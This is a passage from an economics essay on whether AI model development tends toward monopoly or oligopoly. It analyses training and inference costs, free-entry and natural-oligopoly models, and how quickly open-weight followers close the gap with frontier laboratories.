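The fixed cost of a model also recurs. A drug company can sell the same pill for decades, but an AI developer has to replace its model within months or fall behind. If the developer in the example sells 10^16 tokens a year and replaces its model every six months at the same cost, each model produces only 5 × 10^15 tokens. The fixed cost per million tokens doubles to $1, and average cost rises from $2.50 to $3. The replacement might cost less than $5 billion if it builds on earlier experiments, but so far spending has gone up. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by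 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week.

Each new model can bring in less per token than the one before. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $600 million higher without contract discounts and the price cuts that came with new versions, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that cuts its price with every release must sell more tokens each time to cover the same fixed cost.

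### Reasoning models and agents

Early chatbots answered immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, and an agent may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files and testing code, to finish a job. Both use far more tokens per task than early chatbots did, so each task costs more to serve.

Suppose customers bring the developer in the example 100 billion tasks of 10,000 tokens each, or 10^15 tokens in total. Each task costs 2 cents in inference and 5 cents as its share of the $5 billion. Doubling the number of tasks cuts the average cost from 7 cents to 4.5 cents. If the tasks are instead agent jobs that take 500,000 tokens each, inference costs $1 per task and the share of the fixed cost is still 5 cents, so doubling the number of tasks saves only 2.5 cents out of $1.05. When inference is expensive, a large developer has much less of an advantage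 over a small one.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this shift will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and a reply to it. Ord argues that training a model on problems with checkable answers helps mainly by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs, so users get the benefit only by paying for more inference. A developer cannot spread that cost over more users, as it can with the cost of training.

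Ord supports this with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much practice raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much practice to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

Epoch AI replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods could change the slope. More importantly, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, a small OpenAI reasoning model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI estimates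 that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

The estimate has weaknesses. Part of the fall comes from small models that developers train on the output of larger ones, and these models tend to do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI also expects a limit to how small a capable general model can be.

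Both sides can be right about different customers. Inference remains expensive for customers who always want the newest model to do the hardest jobs it can, because each new model makes longer jobs possible. For customers whose needs stay the same, inference soon becomes cheap and the fixed cost matters more again. If inference gets ten times cheaper each year, the $1 agent job in the example would cost 1 cent after two years, well below its 5-cent share of the fixed cost.

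### Doubling training and inference together

Developers can also spend more on training to spend less on inference. One way is to train a smaller model on more data than its size would normally justify, until it performs as well as a larger one that costs more to run. Epoch AI used this tradeoff to work out how strongly returns increase when a developer gets more computing.

Let *T* be the computing a developer uses for training and *I* the computing it uses for inference. Output, which could be lines of code or answers of a given quality, is *f*(*T*, *I*). The derivation needs two assumptions.

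One is that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*,

where *g*(*T*) is the output per unit of inference from a model with training *T*.

The other is that a developer can divide training by any number *x* and make up for it by multiplying inference by *x*^*c*:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*).

Here *c* measures how well training substitutes for inference. If *c* is 1, a developer who halves the training needs twice the inference to get the same output.

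Since *x* can be any number, let it equal *T*. Training then becomes 1, and the second equation gives

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*).

By the first equation, the right side equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies output by

2 × 2^*c* = 2^(1+*c*).

If *c* is 1, output quadruples, because twice as many copies run and each is twice as productive. If *c* is 0.5, output rises 2.8 times, and if *c* is 0, training adds nothing and output only doubles. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1 but considers that estimate very uncertain.

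This strongly favors large developers. If *c* is 1 and two developers each get half of the available chips, each produces a quarter of what a single developer with all the chips would, so together they produce half as much. A large developer can also justify training that would be wasteful for a small one. Suppose another $1 billion of training would cut the cost of inference from $2 to $1 per million tokens. The training pays for itself only if the developer sells more than 10^15 tokens.

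In practice, developers can trade training against inference only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. That alone does not end increasing returns, because a developer that expands both together keeps their ratio within the range. But returns cannot increase forever, because producing a token takes at least some computing, however good the training was.

The model also assumes stable prices. Four times the output brings in four times the revenue only if customers will buy it all at the old price. If the price has to fall by half, revenue only doubles. The computing bill also doubles, so the larger developer earns no more per dollar spent.

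### A monopolist's training budget

Increasing returns do not mean that a developer should train without limit. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much training would bring a developer the highest profit if it had no competitors. (An LLM is a large language model.)

A developer chooses how many weights its model has (*n*), how many tokens to train it on (*d*) and how many tokens to sell (*t*). If a dollar buys *E* calculations, training costs 6*nd*/*E* dollars and inference costs 2*nt*/*E* dollars. With invented values of a trillion for *n*, 100 trillion for *d* and a billion billion for *E*, training costs $600 million and inference costs $2 per million tokens. Doubling the number of weights doubles both figures, so a larger model has higher fixed and marginal costs.

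In return, the developer gets a better model. Hao and Merrill take quality, *q*, to depend on whichever of weights and training text is in shorter supply, so both have to grow together. Multiplying both by ten roughly doubles quality. The price that customers will pay is

*p* = ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*,

where *f*(*q*) rises with quality and the constants ω and δ set how much quality adds to the price and how much extra sales reduce it. Once the developer has chosen the most profitable number of tokens to sell, its profit is

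(ω*f*(*q*) − 2*n*/*E*)² / 4δ − 6*nd*/*E*.

The first term is what it earns from selling tokens after paying for inference. This term is squared because a better model sells more tokens and also earns more on each. The second term is the cost of training. The model is the best size when a little more quality would add as much to the cost of training as to those earnings.

The effect of cheaper computing depends on the supply of training text. With plenty of text, the developer builds a larger model and may spend more on training in total. If the developer has already used all the text it can get, a larger model brings no gain, so cheaper computing only lowers the cost of training. In that case the best training budget is roughly proportional to the square of the amount of text, divided by *E*.

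Hao and Merrill compare their results with the industry's growth, using estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as many calculations and better methods make each calculation three times as useful. If every doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay, the best training budget grows at most 4.1-fold a year. If that price rises in proportion to quality, the limit is 7.6-fold. The computing used in training has grown fivefold a year. They conclude that developers are spending too much on training unless the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

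That comparison is flawed because the fivefold growth is in the number of calculations, while the limits apply to dollars. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as many calculations each year, fivefold growth in calculations is about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is below both limits. Epoch AI's direct estimate of spending growth is lower still, at 2.4-fold. This does not show that developers are spending the right amount, because Hao and Merrill proved only upper limits and expect that tighter ones exist. Their warning about hardware is sounder. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the two limits would fall to 3-fold and 4.7-fold, and continued fivefold growth in calculations would mean fivefold growth in spending, above both limits.

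The model counts only the final training run and omits the experiments that take most of the research budget. If experiments have to grow along with the run, the most profitable budget is smaller than the model implies. A developer with rivals may train more than a monopolist would, because a better AI model also wins customers from other firms. It may train less if it expects rivals to match its new AI model before it has earned back the cost.

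## Natural monopoly and natural oligopoly

Premise 3 in the argument for concentration is that one firm, or very few, can serve the market most cheaply. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, separates this question about costs from the question of how many sellers a market ends up with when the government leaves it alone. Several firms may keep competing even in a market that one of them could supply more cheaply.

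### When one firm is cheapest

The economist William Baumol gave the standard definition in 1977. As Eli Noam quotes it, a natural monopoly is an industry in which "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". Let *C*(*q*) be the cost of producing a quantity *q*. Cost is subadditive at a total output *Q* if, for every way of dividing *Q* among two or more firms,

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂) + … + *C*(*q*ₖ).

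A market is a natural monopoly if this is true at every output that buyers might want.

A firm with a fixed cost *F* and a constant marginal cost *c* always passes the test for natural monopoly. It spends *F* + *cQ* to produce the whole output *Q*, while *k* firms sharing that output spend *kF* + *cQ*. The single firm saves (*k* − 1) × *F*, which is positive however small *F* is. By this test, a phone app written in a weekend is as much a natural monopoly as an electric grid. McNish (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that scholars turned natural monopoly into "a unicorn" that they could describe but never find in the real world. Neither extreme helps much with AI, where it is more useful to ask how much a second firm adds to the total cost.

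One firm can remain the cheapest way to supply a market even after its average cost starts to rise. In Joskow's example, a firm's cost of producing *q* units is 1 + *q*². Its average cost is lowest at one unit, but a single firm remains cheaper than two until output reaches about 1.41 units. Producing two units costs 5 with one firm and a total of 4 with two. An AI developer's costs might rise in this way if it grew too large to manage well. A worldwide shortage of chips would not have the same effect, because two developers serving the same customers would together need as many chips as one.

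When a firm sells several products, economies of scope also matter. These exist when making two products together costs less than making them in separate firms:

*C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁, 0) + *C*(0, *q*₂).

An industry with two products can have economies of scale without being a natural monopoly. If the cost of producing them is *q*₁ + *q*₂ + (*q*₁*q*₂)^(1/3), doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost. But eight units of each cost 20 if one firm makes both products and 16 if two firms make one each.

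Korinek and Vipra expect very large economies of scope in AI, because a single model can correct spelling, plan holidays, find errors in code and give health advice. At high enough volumes, though, a small specialized model would be cheaper for correcting spelling than one large enough to discuss medicine. One firm can train both models, so specialization does not make two firms cheaper than one.

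### Contestability and sunk cost

A single seller does not always have market power. In 1982 Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig described contestable markets, in which newcomers can enter and leave without losing money. The developer described earlier, with a fixed cost of $5 billion and a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens, has an average cost of $2.50 when it sells 10^16 tokens. If a rival could recover its whole $5 billion on leaving, and the developer charged $4, the rival could offer $3.90 and take every customer. The only price that covers the developer's costs without attracting entry is $2.50. Joskow points out that a fully informed regulator could do no better if it had to let the firm break even and set one price per unit for everyone.

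The result fails if the fixed cost is sunk. Once the developer has trained its model, shutting down would not recover the $5 billion, so selling at any price above $2 is better than shutting down. A rival can foresee that its entry would push the price toward $2, too low to recover its own $5 billion, so it stays out. The developer can then charge $4.

A market could remain contestable despite some sunk costs if a newcomer could enter, sell and leave before the incumbent changed its price. Joskow thinks this is rare, since most firms can change prices much faster than they can build capacity. An AI developer can change its prices in an afternoon, but training a model takes months.

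Korinek and Vipra describe the frontier market as contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, citing xAI's quick rise. They use the word more loosely than Baumol, who required that entrants be able to recover their costs when they leave. xAI could have resold its chips but not recovered its spending on research and training runs. Its entry shows that investors will sink money into this market, but it doesn't show that they can get it back.

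Joskow describes a "war of attrition" in which two identical firms hold prices at marginal cost and lose money until one of them gives up. The survivor then charges the full monopoly price, and nobody challenges it because a newcomer would face another price war. Electricity distributors, railways and city transit lines fought such wars in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and cable television companies did so more recently. Korinek and Vipra see a similar history in digital platforms, where companies entered quickly and lost money for years until only one or a few survived to earn monopoly profits.

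Low prices now do not rule out a monopoly later. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That fall could be part of a price war that is still under way.

The war of attrition fits AI badly in one respect. Railway track lasts for decades, so the winner of a railway war kept its prize for a long time. An AI developer has to replace its model within months, so a company that lost one round can wait for the price war to end and then compete with a new model. The winner keeps its accumulated know-how and its income from customers from one round to the next.

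### The case that AI qualifies

Narechania argues in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that the average cost of an answer keeps falling with use, so machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, he concedes that the fixed cost of software is low compared with that of a power plant and a grid, so competition in software wastes less.

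When GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek wrote in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly. By late 2024 many laboratories had caught up, and Vipra and Korinek were less certain, but they thought the rising cost of competing had already contributed to several developers' exits. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai.

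Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the research organization RAND set out five criteria in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024): a homogeneous product, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk cost and network effects. AI clearly has economies of scale and scope. Its research and training costs are sunk, though its chips mostly keep their value. Network effects look weak because, as Korinek and Vipra note, a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join. Homogeneity is the hardest to judge, and it strongly affects how many firms survive.

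RAND's researchers count chips, training data and research as fixed costs and consider the computing used for inference less significant. Goldstein and Salib instead assume that serving customers costs five times as much as training.

### How much a second firm adds

Goldstein and Salib argue that the size of the fixed cost matters only in relation to demand. They use a ping-pong ball factory as an analogy. If one factory can supply the world, building another is a waste. If the first factory is full and buyers want more, a second firm's factory may cost no more than a second factory built by the first firm.

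The ping-pong ball analogy applies to data centers but not to model weights, because a second developer has to pay for its own training run. Suppose a ping-pong ball factory costs $10 million and can meet half of world demand. Supplying the whole market costs $20 million whether one firm owns both factories or two firms own one each. Now suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, and so does a data center that can serve half the market. One developer can train once and build two data centers for $3 billion. Two developers would each have to train a model and build a data center, for a total of $4 billion. A developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips but not another training run.

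Their argument does not depend on the analogy. By their figures, OpenAI's model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to serve to everyone, so a second firm adds 17% to total cost. In any market with one fixed cost and a constant marginal cost, a second equal firm raises total cost by a percentage equal to the fixed cost's share of a single firm's total.

The result changes when *F* includes research. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research computing to final training runs, a $1 billion run comes with a total research bill of about $10.4 billion. One firm then spends $15.4 billion and two together spend $25.8 billion, an increase of 68%. Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025 gives a similar increase of 72%.

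Those percentages are probably too high, because a rival would not have to repeat all of the leader's research. Counting only the final training run gives a figure that is much too low. The true figure is in between, and it changes as the market grows. If serving customers cost $50 billion instead of $5 billion and research stayed at $10.4 billion, a second firm would again add only 17% to total cost.

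Research spending also affects whether a second firm could stay in business. Goldstein and Salib cite expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. If two firms split $13 billion and each paid $1 billion for training and $2.5 billion for inference, each would make $3 billion. If each instead paid $10.4 billion for research and training combined, each would lose $6.4 billion. Even a single firm with all the revenue and inference costs would lose $2.4 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mainly to heavy investment in research and growth. That is reasonable, but it means that today's number of firms depends on investors' expectations about future revenue.

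Duplicated research can also be useful. Goldstein and Salib stress that leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, and that the way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets. Two laboratories waste money if they run the same experiments, but if they try different approaches, they may discover something that one laboratory would have missed.

### How many firms survive

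Economists estimate how many firms a market will have by working out what each firm would earn if a given number entered, then adding firms until one more would lose money. The answer depends on how the firms compete.

In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. Let the price be *p* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output. A firm with marginal cost *c* that produces *q* earns (*a* − *bQ* − *c*) × *q* before fixed costs. It expands until the margin on one more unit equals what it loses because that unit lowers the price of all its others:

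*a* − *bQ* − *c* = *bq*.

With *n* equal firms, *Q* is *nq*, so each produces (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)) and the margin is (*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit, which is the result that Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, reports:

profit = *V* / (*n* + 1)², where *V* = (*a* − *c*)² / *b*.

*V* measures the size of the market. It is four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. Firms enter until this profit just covers *F*, so

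*n* + 1 = √(*V* / *F*).

Suppose that nobody buys tokens at $12 per million, and that each $1 cut in the price adds 10^15 tokens of demand. If the marginal cost is $2 per million tokens, *V* is $100 billion. The market then has room for four firms if each has a fixed cost of $4 billion, and for one if the fixed cost is $25 billion. When the formula gives a fraction, the number of firms rounds down. With a fixed cost of $5 billion, for example, three firms each earn $6.25 billion before fixed costs, but a fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to $4 billion, less than the fixed cost.

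If the market grows while the fixed cost stays the same, the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. Raising *V* from $100 billion to $400 billion increases the number of firms from four to nine. Ellison explains in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that this happens because each new firm divides the customers further and also lowers the price, so the surviving firms have to be larger.

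If both *V* and *F* grow tenfold, the number of firms does not change, so the number depends on how fast demand grows relative to fixed costs. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its spending on computing had been growing about fourfold a year. If *V* and *F* grew at those rates, four firms would become seven. But Anthropic won some of its revenue from rivals, and its spending on computing includes inference, so the comparison only suggests that demand has lately kept pace with fixed costs.

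The number of firms a market can support also depends on how the market is defined. If only a fifth of buyers need the newest model, *V* for those buyers is $20 billion, and a fixed cost of $4 billion leaves room for one firm. Several others could sell cheaper models to everyone else, so the frontier could be a monopoly even if the market as a whole looks competitive.

Cournot competition may describe AI developers even though they publish their prices. Joskow notes that firms that compete on price with fixed capacity can end up with Cournot prices, and AI developers arrange much of their capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

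The table shows what happens in the example when the fixed cost is $4 billion. Buyers' gain is the difference between what the tokens are worth to them and what they pay.

| Firms | Price per million tokens | Profit of each firm before fixed cost | Buyers' gain | Total gain after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | $25.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $33.5 billion |
| 2 | $5.33 | $11.1 billion | $22.2 billion | $36.4 billion |
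| 3 | $4.50 | $6.3 billion | $28.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| 4 | $4.00 | $4.0 billion | $32.0 billion | $32.0 billion |

Four firms enter, but total gains are highest with two. The fourth firm produces 2 × 10^15 tokens, and three-quarters of those replace tokens that its rivals would have sold. Ellison calls this business stealing and proves that it leads to too many firms when products are identical, apart from a possible error of one firm due to rounding. Buyers still do best with four firms. Money that moves from buyers to sellers is a loss to buyers but doesn't reduce the total. The model also leaves out any improvement that competition brings.

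### Identical and different products

If firms selling identical products compete on price, the threat of a price war keeps a second firm out, however small its fixed cost. Tougher price competition can therefore leave a market with fewer firms.

Differences between products change this result. Polo gives the prices that firms charge when buyers value variety and the number *s* measures how closely the products substitute for each other, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With the same demand and costs as before, the results are:

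| Substitutability (*s*) | Price with two firms | Profit of each before fixed cost | Firms that survive a $4 billion fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.33 | $14.8 billion | 5 |
| 0.9 | $2.91 | $4.3 billion | 2 |
| 0.99 | $2.10 | $0.5 billion | 1 |

Small differences between products can keep a second firm in business. At *s* = 0.9 the products are close substitutes and the price is only 91 cents above marginal cost, but that covers the fixed costs of two firms. This is partly because buyers use more in total when they have more variety.

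Narechania accepts that differentiation can sustain several sellers. His example is song recommendation, where one service might match songs by genre and another by the themes of their lyrics. Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to pay for both Claude and ChatGPT indefinitely, even if one is cheaper or better on average.

Measuring *s* for AI models is hard. The 55.3% preference for OpenAI's best model over Google's in 2024 could mean that the answers were nearly interchangeable, or that about half of the users strongly preferred one model and the rest strongly preferred the other. Survey results can be similarly ambiguous. In one survey quoted by Harvard D3, a research institute on business and AI, most respondents used several AI products, perhaps because the products differ or because switching is so easy that they don't need to choose.

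Developers can also influence *s*. A laboratory that expects a price war over general chatbots has a reason to specialize in code or medical research, where its customers will be less tempted by a rival's small discount. Ellison shows that when products differ, the market may have too few firms instead of too many, because a new firm cannot charge for all the benefit of an extra choice.

### When spending on quality grows with the market

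The free-entry formula treats *F* as set by technology, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend, and it spends more when more customers are at stake. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1983 that this can keep the number of firms small in a market of any size, a result they called natural oligopoly. It occurs when firms can raise quality mainly through fixed costs, such as research or advertising, without adding much to the cost of each unit. In a larger market, a firm gains more from each improvement, so the leading firms spend more. Smaller rivals have to match them or lose their customers.

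A simple version of the model shows why market size drops out. Suppose customers spend a total of *S* and choose whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. With *n* equal firms in Cournot competition, each has revenue *S*/*n* and keeps 1/*n* of it, so it earns *S*/*n*² before fixed costs. If one firm raises its quality by 1%, it takes customers from its rivals and its earnings rise by about 2(*n* − 1)²/*n* percent.

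Let β be the percentage by which fixed cost must rise to buy that 1% of quality. Entry continues until fixed cost equals earnings, so a firm stops improving its product when the two percentages are equal:

2(*n* − 1)² / *n* = β.

The number of firms does not depend on *S*, the total amount customers spend. If β is 4.5, the market has four firms whether customers spend $16 billion or $160 billion, but each firm's fixed cost rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. If β is 1, the market has only two firms, because cheaper quality improvements intensify competition and leave room for fewer firms.

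In Hao and Merrill's model, multiplying both the number of weights and the amount of training text by ten roughly doubles quality. That takes 100 times as much computing, which gives a rough β of 6.6 for AI and room for five firms. Goldstein and Salib believe that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If it takes 1,000 times as much, β is about 10 and there is room for six firms. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume that customers will pay twice as much for a model that scores twice as high.

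The result also depends on quality coming from fixed costs. Better training data and better methods meet this condition, but adding weights does not, because a larger model costs more to run. Reasoning models don't meet it either, because much of their quality comes from inference, which adds to the cost of each use.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Makers of salt and sugar have little reason to advertise, and those industries could be less concentrated in larger markets. In industries where advertising persuades buyers, companies in larger countries advertised more, and the leading firms kept a large share of the market. The theory gives only a minimum level of concentration, so it allows more concentrated markets, including monopolies.

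The AI industry fits this account well in some ways. Developers have increased spending as their actual and expected revenue have grown, and the number of laboratories at the frontier has stayed small. But the industry is only a few years old and investors have funded much of the spending, so it is too early to tell whether the leading group would stay the same size if developers had to fund themselves from revenue.

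### Railways, airlines, drugs and operating systems

Railway track is a large sunk cost that serves a limited number of customers, because a company cannot move it to another city. Joskow makes a similar point about gas pipes. A gas company may reach its most efficient size at about 3 million customers, but having two companies lay pipes down the same street would still be wasteful. An AI developer, by contrast, can use the same weights to answer requests from customers in many countries. That makes the fixed cost easier to spread over a large market, and lets every developer in the world compete for the same customer.

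Railways lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying track had also halved every eight months, roughly how fast they think the cost of training a model of given ability falls. After two years, a second railway could copy the first for an eighth of the price. The comparison works well for customers who are happy with the original route, but less well for those who always want the newest one, because the leader is still paying full price to build it.

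Airlines also have high fixed costs, and governments once regulated their fares and routes, but Joskow lists them among the industries that clearly lacked the features of a natural monopoly. An airline that fails on one route can move the aircraft to another or sell it, so it can recover most of its investment. An AI developer can likewise reuse or sell its chips, but its spending on a training run is largely sunk, and the resulting model can become obsolete within a year.

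Drug companies spend heavily on research, and patents give them a monopoly on each drug, yet the industry has many large firms. One reason is that research on heart disease doesn't help a company sell cancer drugs. A company that spends twice as much as its rivals on one disease dominates only the market for treating that disease. AI models are more general, so a developer with a better model may win customers in law, programming and customer service at the same time. If specialized models turned out to be much better than general ones, the AI market would look more like the market for drugs.

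Operating systems are the closest match to model weights on cost, because copying software costs almost nothing. Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers in the 1990s. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it, and people bought it because most programs ran on it. Low copying costs alone don't explain its dominance, since many kinds of software with the same cost structure have several successful sellers. On smartphones, the same feedback between users and programmers left two main systems, Apple's iOS and Google's Android.

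Language models have much less of this advantage, since a company can often send the same request to another developer's model. But they could acquire it. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, and within a year customers had made more than 100,000, some linked to outside services. Korinek and Vipra think this may be the first step in turning ChatGPT into a platform. If businesses come to depend on tools that work with only one model, a rival would need more than an equally good model at a lower price to win them over.

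## How long a lead lasts

Premise 4 in the argument for concentration is that rivals cannot soon match the leader at low cost. The shorter the lead, the faster the leader must earn back its spending. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop, and its price falls to marginal cost once rivals match it. If rivals need a year to do so, the developer must earn about $420 million a month above its running costs to break even. If they need four months, it must earn $1.25 billion a month.

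### Falling costs and diminishing returns

Goldstein and Salib argue that a developer can cheaply match the world's best model if it waits six months, and they expect this to stay true indefinitely. They give two reasons. First, Epoch AI researchers estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less than the leader falls only a little behind.

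Better methods halve the cost of matching a model too slowly to explain a six-month lag by themselves. After six months, matching a $1 billion model would still cost about $590 million. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would have to wait more than two years for better methods to make up the difference.

Diminishing returns help followers more. In Hao and Merrill's model, doubling quality takes 100 times as much computing, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing gets about 71% of its quality. If doubling takes 1,000 times as much, the developer gets 79%. Real followers face a computing gap of roughly this size. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But a model that is 79% as good is not "just as good", so something else must be closing the rest of the gap.

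DeepSeek V3, Goldstein and Salib's main example, fits the eight-month trend closely. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations and training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and halving every eight months over that period gives the same sixfold fall. The reported cost fell much further, from more than $100 million to just over $5 million. Cheaper chip time may explain part of the difference, and the two companies may have counted different expenses.

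SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, objected that the $5 million figure for training V3 leaves out the research DeepSeek needed to learn how to train so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done that research.

Their reply is fair as a comparison of the two companies. If final runs made up 9.6% of research computing at both, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the totals would be about $52 million for V3 and $1 billion for GPT-4, so V3 would still cost a twentieth as much. But $52 million is ten times the famous figure for V3. Newcomers can skip that research only because DeepSeek published its methods, and those methods only get them a model like V3, which dates from December 2024. To match today's best model, they would need knowledge that its developer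 has not published.

More recent followers have used less computing than the trend predicts. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. The model scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, with about an eleventh of the training computing. On the trend, six months of better methods would have cut the computing needed by only about 40%. Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's training computing as speculative, but the estimate would have to be several times too high for the trend alone to explain the result.

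*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay, questions whether training becomes exponentially more efficient. It argues that many of the gains come from adjustments to particular chips and model sizes, and that each adjustment can save only a limited amount. It gives more credit to distillation and to training data written by human experts. If that is right, a follower's low costs depend more on having a leader to learn from than on the passage of time.

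### Learning from the leader

Followers can learn a leader's methods without stealing its weights. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most laboratories described their model designs fairly openly. Korinek and Vipra report that fierce competition ended this openness, which made it harder for newcomers to catch up. Newcomers can still hire people who know the leader's methods, but they have to pay a premium to do so.

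A follower can also start from someone else's open weights and skip the most expensive part of training. More than 150,000 published models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a count from the model-sharing website Hugging Face cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

In distillation, a follower sends a large number of questions to a leader's stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $2.5 million. The follower learns only what the leader's model can already do, so distillation by itself cannot put the follower ahead.

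In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a cycle. A frontier laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then other laboratories work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview opened a lead in September 2024 by reasoning at length before answering. A DeepSeek model matched its scores eight and a half months later, in May 2025.

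### The gap in 2026

The gap between open and closed models is the best available measure of how fast followers move, though it leaves out followers that keep their weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by taking an open model's score on a broad set of tests and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

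On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score of 337 matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was 177 days behind. By then, Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

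Developers in several countries now release open weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

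Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its test is lenient because it allows for chance in the scores. Researchers randomly redrew the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the draws. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

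Forecasts that the gap will vanish have a poor record. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line in one index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date, though on a related index. Dborin himself had doubted the projection, since the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

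Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time has halved with each era, falling to 4.8 months for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the latest one. The trend is based on only three eras, and the researchers chose the models and tests themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were also releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so they had released about three more by the time an open model matched Opus 4.5.

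The gap depends on the kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it from the length of software tasks that models can finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on hacking and furniture assembly.

| Type of work | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
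| Hacking, tested on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in earlier tests) |
| Hacking, tested on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Following furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

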